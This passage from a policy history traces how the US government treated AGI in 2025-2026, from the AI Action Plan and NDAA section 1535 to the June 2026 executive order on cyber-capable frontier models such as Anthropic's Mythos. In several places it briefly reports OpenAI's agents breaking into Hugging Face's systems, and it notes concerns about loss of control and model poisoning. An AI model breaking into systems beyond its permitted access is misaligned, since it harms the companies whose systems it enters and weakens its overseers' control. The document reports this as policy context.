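Sacks's evidence did not justify his confident tone. In most versions of the story he was attacking, the leader pulls away only after AI can do most AI research. AI could not do that in August 2025, so both believers and sceptics would have expected the leading models to have similar capabilities. That similarity was evidence against a take-off having already begun, but little evidence about what would happen in 2027. Sacks partly conceded this when he wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could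 change". He also argued that models could not set their own objectives, which became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Still, Sacks described what a decisive lead would look like and gave his reasons for not expecting one, which Biden's officials had avoided doing. That August, Krishnan similarly called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

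Neither man later showed much sympathy for the other side. In January 2026 Sacks warned that pessimism about AI could cost America the race (Fortune, 2026). In August he accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Krishnan left at the end of June 2026. The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* credits him with helping to arrange early government access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. This suggests that he took the security risks of frontier models seriously, though early access is useful whatever one thinks of AGI.

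### Disbelief or preparation

The 2025 AI Action Plan leaves out AGI, perhaps because the White House didn't believe in it. Within weeks, one of the plan's three signatories called AGI overhyped. The plan treats slow adoption as the main problem, promises workers that AI will not replace them, and describes dominance in terms of industry and exports.

The blogger thezvi read the plan differently in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He thought the drafters were trying to prepare the country for AGI and its risks as well as they could without saying so. He pointed to the provisions on interpretability, evaluations and emergency computing, several of which surprised him. He also saw no contradiction in calling AI a new industrial revolution and leaving AGI out, since AI might well be one even if nobody ever builds AGI.

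Ball later confirmed a good part of this. In June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he called the plan a "strange hermeneutics" exercise, meaning that different readers would understand it differently. He had written for Washington as it was in 2025, but also for the same people a little later, when they might be "30% more AGI pilled", or more convinced that AGI was coming. He hoped they would then reread it differently. He had expected models with frightening cyber capabilities by late 2025 or early 2026, and says he predicted much of this publicly. He also told 80,000 Hours that some form of superintelligence was very likely within twenty years.

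The plan's drafters had received a submission that raised AGI. It came from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball became a senior fellow after he left government, and gave three reasons why the country needed a plan: competition with China, barriers to adoption, and the "sui generis nature of AGI", meaning that AGI was unlike anything else. The plan discusses the first two throughout but leaves out the third.

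Another possibility is that the drafters believed in AGI but thought the term would only start arguments. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary published a week after the plan, welcomes the omission because AGI has no clear definition and policy should concentrate on careful adoption.

The text alone doesn't show whether the plan was meant to prepare for AGI, because every provision in the table above has an ordinary justification. A government that had never heard of AGI would still want reliable models and data centres that spies cannot enter. Most likely, Ball was preparing for AGI, Sacks was not, and the wording suited both. But Ball's private intention is weak evidence of the government's view, because officials who disagreed with him could carry out every provision without considering AGI. Some of the critics whose views thezvi collected thought the precautions were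 not urgent or forceful enough, perhaps because nobody had written down the measures' main purpose.

Ball came to think that he had perhaps been playing "five-dimensional chess", and that the plan read more like three dozen separate objectives than one strategy. He estimated that 30 to 40% of it had been implemented. Officials had begun to take frontier models more seriously, as he had hoped, but he disliked much of what they did. He was unhappy that they had imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice, because foreign partners had told him they feared exactly that. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes him calling the June 2026 executive order a mistake and a significant loss for the Sacks wing of the administration.

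Ball takes AGI more seriously than Sacks does, but he fears that a government monopoly on frontier AI would threaten civil liberties. He wants the technology spread so widely that banks, universities and every industry have a stake in it. Someone who believes in AGI can therefore prefer the Action Plan to a Manhattan Project.

### The National Security Strategy

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (November 2025) gave AI a higher formal rank. It listed five "core, vital national interests" abroad, four of which concern regions of the world. The fifth is that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", should "drive the world forward". This put the Action Plan's idea of winning on the same level as keeping hostile powers out of the Western Hemisphere.

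The strategy also includes a military claim that the Action Plan lacks. In a passage on Asia, the White House named AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the fields that "will decide the future of military power", and called for research to keep the American advantage in them. It made this claim about all three technologies, not AI alone, and it did not argue that the first country to master any of them would be safe from competition afterwards. Neither passage mentions AGI.

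The 2025 National Security Strategy says that the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself" and must also stop any other country from achieving it. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to acquire an asset that would put America permanently beyond its rivals' reach. "Global AI dominance" seems to have meant the leading position in an industry. The economic part of the strategy's section on Asia is headed "The Ultimate Stakes", which suggests that the White House thought the contest with China would be won through economics.

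### AGI gets a line of its own

In August 2026 Kratsios's office produced a companion to that strategy which, unlike the earlier document, mentions AGI. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) lists "potentially transformative emerging technologies" whose timing and consequences for security are uncertain, starting with AI and autonomy, followed by biotechnology and quantum technology. It states that "approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence" could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats".

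Within thirteen months, the White House had gone from a 103-point plan that did not use the term AGI to a strategy that treats AGI as a real possibility. The strategy said the country should lead in these fields to lower the risk of being surprised by a breakthrough. It also told agencies to keep assessing emerging technologies, so that officials could decide where to compete, where to deny rivals an advantage and where mutual restraint would serve America better. Including restraint as an option suggests that the White House did not see these technologies only as a prize to be won.

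Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (2026) sorted the strategy's technologies into four levels and found AGI on the lowest, among things to watch for the long term. Present-day military AI was on the top level with submarines and space, but the White House wanted only "competitive advantage" in AI, compared with "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space. Perhaps the drafters were being realistic, since China was close behind in AI, but the aim was still modest for a technology that the same administration had said would decide the future of military power.

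### The five tests

| Test | Action Plan, July 2025 | National Security Strategy, November 2025 | Science and technology strategy, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | No | Not in its main passages on AI | Yes, in one line |
| Studied | Frontier models and foreign projects, but not AGI as such | Monitoring of technological advances in general | Continuing assessments of emerging technologies |
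| Ranked | AI as a whole near the top | AI as a whole within a core interest | Military AI at the top, AGI among long-term possibilities |
| Called decisive | No | AI and two other fields "will decide" military power | No |
| Matched | Permits, land, exports and some research | A call to invest in research | Guidance for federal research |

On the second test, the Action Plan improves slightly on Biden's directives. Intelligence on foreign frontier projects and regular assessments of American and Chinese models would give officials much of what they needed to see a rival approaching AGI, but nobody was assigned to work out what would follow if a rival reached it.

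The fifth test is harder to apply, because the White House expected companies to pay for most of the construction and saw its own task as removing obstacles. The Genesis Mission of November 2025 brought little new money. That may have been about the right commitment for a race measured by market share, since American companies were already investing heavily. But if officials had thought the first AGI would settle the contest with China, they would have been leaving the outcome to a few private firms.

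## AGI as a contingency to plan for: Congress, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

In section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to form a committee of very senior officials and work out what AGI would mean for the armed forces. The act named AGI, a term the White House had avoided in its AI Action Plan five months earlier. Congress wanted the Pentagon to have a plan in case AGI arrived, but it did not declare that AGI was close or that the first country to have it would gain a permanent lead.

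### What a plan shows about belief

A contingency is an event that may never happen but would matter enough to justify preparing for it. Military staffs routinely plan for such events. Between the world wars, American officers kept one plan for a war with Japan, called Orange, and another for a war with the British Empire, called Red, which included an invasion of Canada. They thought war with Japan quite possible and war with the British Empire very unlikely, but this would have been hard to tell from the plans alone.

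The amount planners spend on preparing is better evidence of what they believe. Preparing for an event is worthwhile if it costs less than p × B, where p is the probability of the event and B is what preparing would save if it happened. Suppose a good plan for AGI would be worth $10 billion to the United States if AGI arrived, and a year of study costs $5 million. The study is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is better than 1 in 2,000. Chessen and Martell estimate that a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $100 billion a year today. At the same odds, a year of it would have to be worth more than $200 trillion if AGI arrived.

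So a legislator can vote for a study while thinking that AGI is decades away or probably impossible. The vote also doesn't imply a belief that AGI would be decisive, since governments plan for events that countries recover from, such as earthquakes and epidemics.

### Section 1535

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), Congress gave the secretary of defence until 1 April 2026 to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary, who handles much of the department's daily management, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Eleven other officials have seats, including the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add others. Congress did not give a seat to the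 under secretary for policy, which is odd for a committee meant to plan for a contingency, because that under secretary's office reviews the military's war plans.

The committee has six duties:

- Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI.
- Forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons.
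- Assess where rivals are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
- Work out how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect future commanders.
- Write a strategy for adopting it, with measurable goals, an estimate of the resources required, and ways for people to override it.
- Find ways to defend against a rival's use of advanced AI, including AGI.

The first duty is defined relative to the most advanced AI that exists, so next year's ordinary models will fall within it. The committee could therefore write mostly about the next generation of chatbots and give AGI only a paragraph.

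Congress required the forecast to consider several routes to AGI, including frontier models, "world models" (which learn to predict how their surroundings will change) and neuromorphic computing (which imitates the way nerve cells work). It must also cover agents, cognitive science, new chip designs and infrastructure. That breadth makes sense because legislators didn't know which approach would work, but it is a lot to ask of people who already have some of the busiest jobs in the Pentagon.

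Congress also worded its request about rivals cautiously. It asked the committee to find out about "any pursuit or development" of AGI by adversaries, which leaves open whether any adversary is pursuing it. Jacob Helberg of the China commission, by contrast, had told reporters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI.

The committee must meet at least once every three months, and the deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report may have a classified annex, but he must publish the rest. If he complies, the public will get an official account of what the Pentagon expects from AGI, which neither NSM-25 nor the Action Plan provided. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

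### The Senate bill behind it

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, had introduced the original version on 31 July 2025, eight days after the Action Plan came out. He chaired the Senate subcommittee that heard Mitre's testimony on AGI that spring. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) named the new body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Its co-chairs, deadlines and public report were the same as in the final act.

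Rounds defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". That is a low bar, since a system would need only the potential to match human intelligence, and only across most tasks rather than all. The final act does not define AGI. For AI, it uses the definition in the 2019 defence act, which covers a lot of ordinary software.

Other changes between Rounds's proposal and the final act follow the same pattern. Rounds wanted an assessment of rivals' progress "towards the goal" of AGI, wording that assumes AGI is a goal. He also wanted a strategy for adopting AGI itself, and wanted the committee to consider purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. Governments use these tools to get private firms to build things the market would not otherwise pay for. A Pentagon promise to buy AGI from whoever built it would have resembled the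 China commission's crash programme but cost less. The final act only requires the committee to estimate "broad resource requirements".

The negotiators also improved on Rounds's bill by requiring regular meetings and asking how a commander would overrule a machine. His bill had mentioned ethical and policy guardrails but included neither.

Perhaps the negotiators dropped the definition to avoid an argument, or because they wanted the committee to look at advanced AI more widely. Either way, the committee will have to choose its own definition, and its conclusions may depend on the choice. Under Rounds's definition, someone could tell Congress in January 2027 that AGI already exists, while it might still be some way off under the China commission's, which required a system to beat the sharpest human minds at every task. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial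 general intelligence*, which reported the compromise text in December 2025, used IBM's definition.

Readers also differ over whether this is an AGI committee. DefenseScoop put AGI in the headline. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, sums up section 1535 in one sentence, which describes a committee that will shape "advanced AI strategy" and does not mention AGI.

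### Whether the committee has met

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline, that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met. The act does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the committee may have been working in private. But Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold worried that its members would hand the work to subordinates, who would write something that satisfied Congress and put off the difficult disagreements. Depending on when it started, the committee might meet only three or four times before its report was due.

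The timetable is slow. The Pentagon has more than thirteen months from the signing of the act to report, while Roosevelt's uranium committee reported three weeks after he first heard about Einstein's letter. A quick report is not necessarily a good one, and the uranium committee's did not lead to much. But frontier models changed so much during 2026 that anything the Pentagon's committee wrote in the spring would have needed rewriting by the autumn.

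The same officials had more urgent instructions to adopt AI quickly. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, predicted that AI would redefine military affairs over the next decade. It described this change as "a race" to adopt military AI faster than America's adversaries. As Basumallik and colleagues noted, Secretary Pete Hegseth also wrote in that January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how well a system does what its designers intend. Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, added a 120-day review of purchasing so that the department could adopt new models more quickly.

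Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, has a seat on the steering committee by law. He testified to a House subcommittee in May, and his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) introduced its subject as how his office was equipping the most demanding parts of the department. A department that ranks adoption first will probably treat the committee as an obligation to get through.

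### What members of Congress wanted to know

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth on 3 March, four weeks before the deadline for setting up the committee. He asked for a staff briefing within 60 days and suggested six subjects for the committee to study. His office published the letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

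Three of Banks's questions concern what American officials knew about China. He wanted to know how well they could predict the abilities of Chinese models before release, which scientists and policymakers shaped Chinese thinking about AGI and superintelligence, and how securely Chinese developers worked. He also asked for the Pentagon's estimate of the gap between the two countries in model performance and total training computation. Kaplan's later figures for Anthropic's models suggest that computation can understate how close a country is to the frontier.

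Two more subjects are how China might sabotage or poison an American model during its development, and whether the United States would notice if China trained an advanced system in a hidden data centre. To detect such a centre, Banks suggested looking for unusual flows of chips and demands for power and cooling.

Banks's remaining questions matter most for the idea of a decisive asset. He asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress would be self-reinforcing, and whether this could then "allow one side to achieve an enduring AI lead over the other". He also asked whether Chinese leaders were aiming for this and how anyone would detect that they were close.

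Banks stated the problem better than the China commission had in its call for a Manhattan Project, because he named a mechanism that could make a lead last. The commissioners had only asserted that coming first was critical. But Banks put it as a question. He wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow, and that it was "wise for the Department to prepare for a variety of possibilities". Jake Sullivan had reasoned similarly in 2024, though he did not ask about an enduring lead.

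Others in Congress worried more about AGI's dangers than its advantages. At a June 2025 hearing of the House select committee on China, its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act", which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked the witnesses what would happen if a country lost control of such a system. Although the hearing was about competition with China, both members spent their time on a hazard that the two countries would share.

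### The AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026, with no sign of the steering committee, Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, proposed a much more ambitious measure for the fiscal 2027 defence act. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the chief digital and AI officer run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative".

Harrigan defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyber attack, autonomy, persuasion, research and self-improvement. The Pentagon would divide AGI into tiers by what a system could do, and use them to decide what to buy and what spies should look for. This avoids much of the argument over when AGI has "arrived", because a system could reach one tier and fall short of the next.

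Under the amendment, the Pentagon would:

- run war games in which AGI caused a crisis, upset existing war plans or gave the United States an opportunity
- write response plans for those crises, including how to work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters
- look for gaps in its legal powers to carry out the plans
- protect model weights, and the key ideas behind them, from foreign states
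- feed the findings into the armed forces' contingency and campaign plans within a year

Section 1535 calls for forecasts and a strategy, but Harrigan wanted military contingency plans that a commander could use.

Two of the other duties go further. The Pentagon would design limits on the spread of AGI, borrowing where useful from the Department of Energy's rules for Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. Such information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. If applied strictly to AI, this principle would stop companies from publishing research and perhaps from selling their best models. Harrigan asked only for a review of the Energy Department's practices.

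The Pentagon would also assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project to develop artificial general intelligence". The assessment would have to cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staff, emergency plans and defences against Chinese spies. The China commission had specified almost none of this in 2024. Harrigan was proposing an assessment, not the project itself, and the assessment might conclude that the government should leave the work to companies.

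The amendment would require at least half the technical staff to have a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Staff would spend at least 90 days at a time working in leading AI laboratories. Every general and admiral would take a course covering progress towards AGI and the difficulty of controlling it. A separate analytical cell would track China's progress and produce a classified assessment at least once a year. The amendment does not specify funding for any of this.

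| | Senate bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | AGI Steering Committee | AI Futures Steering Committee | AGI Preparedness Initiative |
| Definition of AGI | Potential to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks | None | Matches or exceeds experts in a wide variety of domains |
| Rivals | Assess their progress towards AGI | Assess their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI | Track them continuously, with yearly classified assessments |
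| Government's part in AGI | Adopt it, perhaps with loans or purchase commitments | Adopt it under human oversight | Consider building it |
| Result | A report | A report and a policy | War games, response plans and changes to war plans |
| End date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 | None |

The House adopted a Harrigan amendment on this subject in July. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a running list of amendments for members on the floor, includes it as number 153. The list describes it as changing the duties of the chief digital and AI officer to "prioritize tracking PRC AI capabilities" and to prepare against hostile AI. The description doesn't mention AGI, but these one-line summaries leave out a lot, so it doesn't show how much of the June wording survived.

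Few House members can have thought much about Harrigan's amendment, so its adoption doesn't show that the House had come to believe in AGI. Members approved it by voice vote in a block of 54 amendments. Others in the block concerned LED lighting on Navy ships, treatment for babies with flattened heads, and naming a warship after the city of Phoenix. The block gave Harrigan a good way to get his idea into a large bill, but the rules allow at most 40 minutes of debate on a block, or about 44 seconds for each amendment in this one.

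The House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the passage of the whole bill that month. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version. The two chambers still had to agree on one text, and the steering committee's history shows how much an AGI provision can change at that stage.

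### The intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment*, released in March 2026, did not mention AGI or superintelligence (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). It covered AI in a little over a page, after sections on drug trafficking, migration, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic.

The agencies did take AI seriously. They called it "a defining technology for the 21st century" and wrote that global leadership in AI gave the United States a first-mover advantage. They judged that China was the most capable competitor and aimed to displace the United States as leader by 2030. They also thought it essential for humans to keep control of the machines. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described AI as a major subtheme of the document.

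But "first-mover advantage" need not mean a lasting advantage, and the agencies wrote in the next sentence that other powers' progress was already challenging it. Their examples, such as choosing targets, sorting through intelligence and designing weapons, involve AI that exists or soon will. They thought China's strength lay partly in using AI at scale. These views are close to those of the 2021 commission.

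They used their strongest language for a different technology, quantum computing, writing that its early developers will give their countries "an extraordinary technological advantage over others". They explained that a powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects government, financial and medical information. No country had built one, and the agencies could not say when anyone would.

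The assessment deals mainly with the year ahead, but the agencies still included quantum computing, which makes it harder to explain the omission of AGI on the grounds that it might be further off. Quantum computing may have been easier to write about because it has a clear threshold, which is whether a machine can break current encryption. AGI has no such test, and agencies that must agree on a text might well have avoided it. They may also have covered it in classified work. The public assessment shows only that AGI was not among the threats they wanted Congress and the public to hear about in March 2026.

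The document also dated quickly. Its section on cyber threats covers four hostile states, criminals and activists, but does not discuss AI. Four months later, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems.

Some officials were more worried than the assessment suggests. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a survey released in September 2026, in which dozens of serving and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents were serving or had served in the Defense Department. The survey may well have attracted people who already cared about the subject, so it is weak evidence about officials in general. But it suggests that a lack of worried officials was not the reason AGI was absent from official documents.

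### The five tests

Section 1535 passes the first test because Congress put AGI into a statute, which binds the Pentagon until the section expires or Congress repeals it. On paper, it also passes the second, as the first law in this history to give named officials the job of finding out what AGI would mean, including if a rival had it. Neither Biden's directives nor Trump's Action Plan had assigned that job. It is unclear whether anyone was doing it by the summer of 2026.

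The evidence on how highly the government ranked AGI among its priorities is mixed. Congress assigned the subject to some of the most senior people in the Pentagon, which suggests it thought AGI important, but it gave them no extra staff or money and asked them to meet four times a year. The Pentagon's own strategy put faster adoption of AI first, and the intelligence agencies left AGI off their public list of threats.

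None of the adopted texts calls AGI decisive. Senator Banks came closest when he asked whether a lead could be enduring, which shows that he at least understood what the stakes might be. His question also belongs in a contingency plan, because a one-year lead calls for a very different response from a permanent one.

On the fifth test, Congress committed almost nothing. The same defence act required the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. The guidance would be useful, but it would not oblige companies to do anything. This is about the level of commitment to expect from people who thought there was some chance of AGI and had not decided what it would do.

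### Three bills to regulate frontier models

Members of Congress had also put forward three larger proposals by early December 2026, but none is law. Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. These powers would go well beyond Biden's 2023 reporting rule.

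Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. She complained, among other things, that the Trump administration was already deciding who could have the newest models, one company at a time. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her bill is based on the view that some models are dangerous enough for the government to stop, and that Congress should decide how. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after the break-in at Hugging Face, because he was concerned about what a model might do before its release.

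Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. That requirement suits a model that might help a terrorist make a pathogen. It is less suited to the danger Banks described, because a company that had automated its own research might gain more by keeping the model to itself.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to addressing that danger. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models that the public would never see. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grew, on the premise that the pace of progress may itself be a threat.

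Someone who thought the first country to reach AGI would win permanently might support the evaluators, who would tell the government how close each company was. The same person would hesitate over the speed limit unless China accepted one too. All three bills treat advanced AI mainly as a hazard, and none would have the government build or own it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028.

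## Frontier models as a cyber and military capability: the directives of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models, and three days later he signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI. He was responding to models that companies had already built, including one that had alarmed his officials that spring, whereas Congress had asked the Pentagon to plan for the possible arrival of AGI.

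### The alarm over Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model it declined to release publicly. In the company's own tests, Mythos had found hidden software flaws at a scale and speed that no existing tool or human team could match, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the legal blog Notice & Comment.

A flaw of this kind lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, such as hand over customers' records. Attackers use the flaw by writing code called an exploit. Finding a serious flaw and writing a working exploit could take experts weeks or months, which limited how many attacks anyone could mount. A model that does this work cheaply removes that limit, but it is just as useful to the software's owners if they get it first. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to a small group of vetted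 organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that Anthropic had already been talking to the government about the model's uses in attack and defence.

Senior officials' first known response to Mythos was to protect the financial system from it. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to get them to prepare for Mythos and similar models that might follow (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said it was appropriate because the bankers were already in town (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model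 Risks, Sources Say*, 2026).

Other agencies soon became involved. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means repeatedly querying an American model and training another model to imitate its answers. On 5 May CAISI, the government's testing centre for AI, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release (AI Law Wiki (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. The Pentagon also arranged for eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Meanwhile OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, so within two months of the Mythos announcement a second company had a model whose hacking skills worried the government.

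Observers could tell that policy was changing, but not in which direction. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in mid-May that the administration had signalled "inconsistently and ambiguously" that it wanted to understand frontier models better. They thought officials might have concluded that the armed forces and businesses would not adopt systems they couldn't trust.

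### The draft that Trump turned down

Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May, with technology executives in attendance, but he called it off a few hours beforehand. The draft asked, but did not require, developers to give the government access to their most capable models 90 days before public release. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of it and didn't want to get in the way of the US lead in AI. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

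He may have had other reasons. Some sources for Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) mentions reports that David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser, had raised concerns.

The version Trump signed without a ceremony on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30. It also gave a role to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that houses CAISI, whom the first draft had not mentioned, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

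Whether 90 days would have endangered the American lead depends on which lead Trump meant. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and hold back each new model for 90 days. Their customers would be only about three months ahead of customers in China, but their own researchers would still be six months ahead, as long as they could keep using the model during the review. The delay would therefore do much more harm in a race for market share, which is how the White House had defined the AI race the year before, than in a race to build AGI.

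### How a model becomes "covered"

Trump built the review around a new category, the "covered frontier model", in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, write a classified test of how well AI models carry out cyber operations, and set the score at which a model counts as covered.
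2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon.
4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on secrecy, security and intellectual property.
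5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

The 30 days are the last before release to trusted partners, although many news reports described them as the last month before public release. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might wait much longer. Trump set no minimum for how long partners would have a model before the public, and he gave officials no power to stop the release if they disliked what they found.

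Biden had based his threshold on the amount of computation used in training, which becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Testing what a model can do avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on how much computation went into training. But the government can only test models it has access to, and a company cannot use a secret threshold to work out whether its model is likely to be covered.

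The category is also narrower than it sounds. It would almost certainly include an AGI, since an AGI would match human experts in every field, including hacking, but it would also include a specialised hacking tool. The order would not cover a model that excelled at biology or AI research unless it was also good at cyber operations.

Much of the rest of the order is about defence. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening government networks and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share the flaws they found and decide which to repair first. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who used AI to break into computers.

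### A voluntary review and a compulsory licence

Trump added that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence or approval for developing or releasing them. This wording did not remove any power to require one that officials already had under other laws, so it was weaker than the ban on licensing that Defense One described.

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, in a letter requiring the company to get a licence before exporting them or giving any foreigner access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had added safeguards, according to the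 Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

Late that month OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved the recipients one at a time. This account comes from *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report that quotes the CSET analyst Jessica Ji. She called the arrangement soft compliance. The programme was voluntary in name, she said, but a company could not really refuse once the White House decided that its model was a security risk. Five Democratic senators complained that companies needed clear public rules instead of shifting instructions.

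On the day Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had called it a step in the right direction but warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The export letter did affect Anthropic, but it came from a different department and relied on a different law. The department withdrew the letter after Anthropic improved its safeguards, so officials may have been worried about the models rather than retaliating against the company.

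The episode shows that the White House was willing to override a company when it saw an immediate danger. It also suggests that officials regarded Mythos and Fable as unsafe products. They let foreign customers back in because safeguards against misuse had improved, which would have been a poor reason if they had thought that having these models would decide the contest with China.

### NSPM-11

Trump had the armed forces and spies mainly in mind in NSPM-11, which the White House published as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It has four pillars:

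- **Adoption.** Agencies should find missions where AI would help, remove needless barriers, and get the best frontier models to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** They should adjust commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers, and build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.
- **Assurance.** They must make sure that their systems are reliable and controllable, and that no outsider can switch them off.
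- **Accountability.** They may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain responsible for seeing that they don't.

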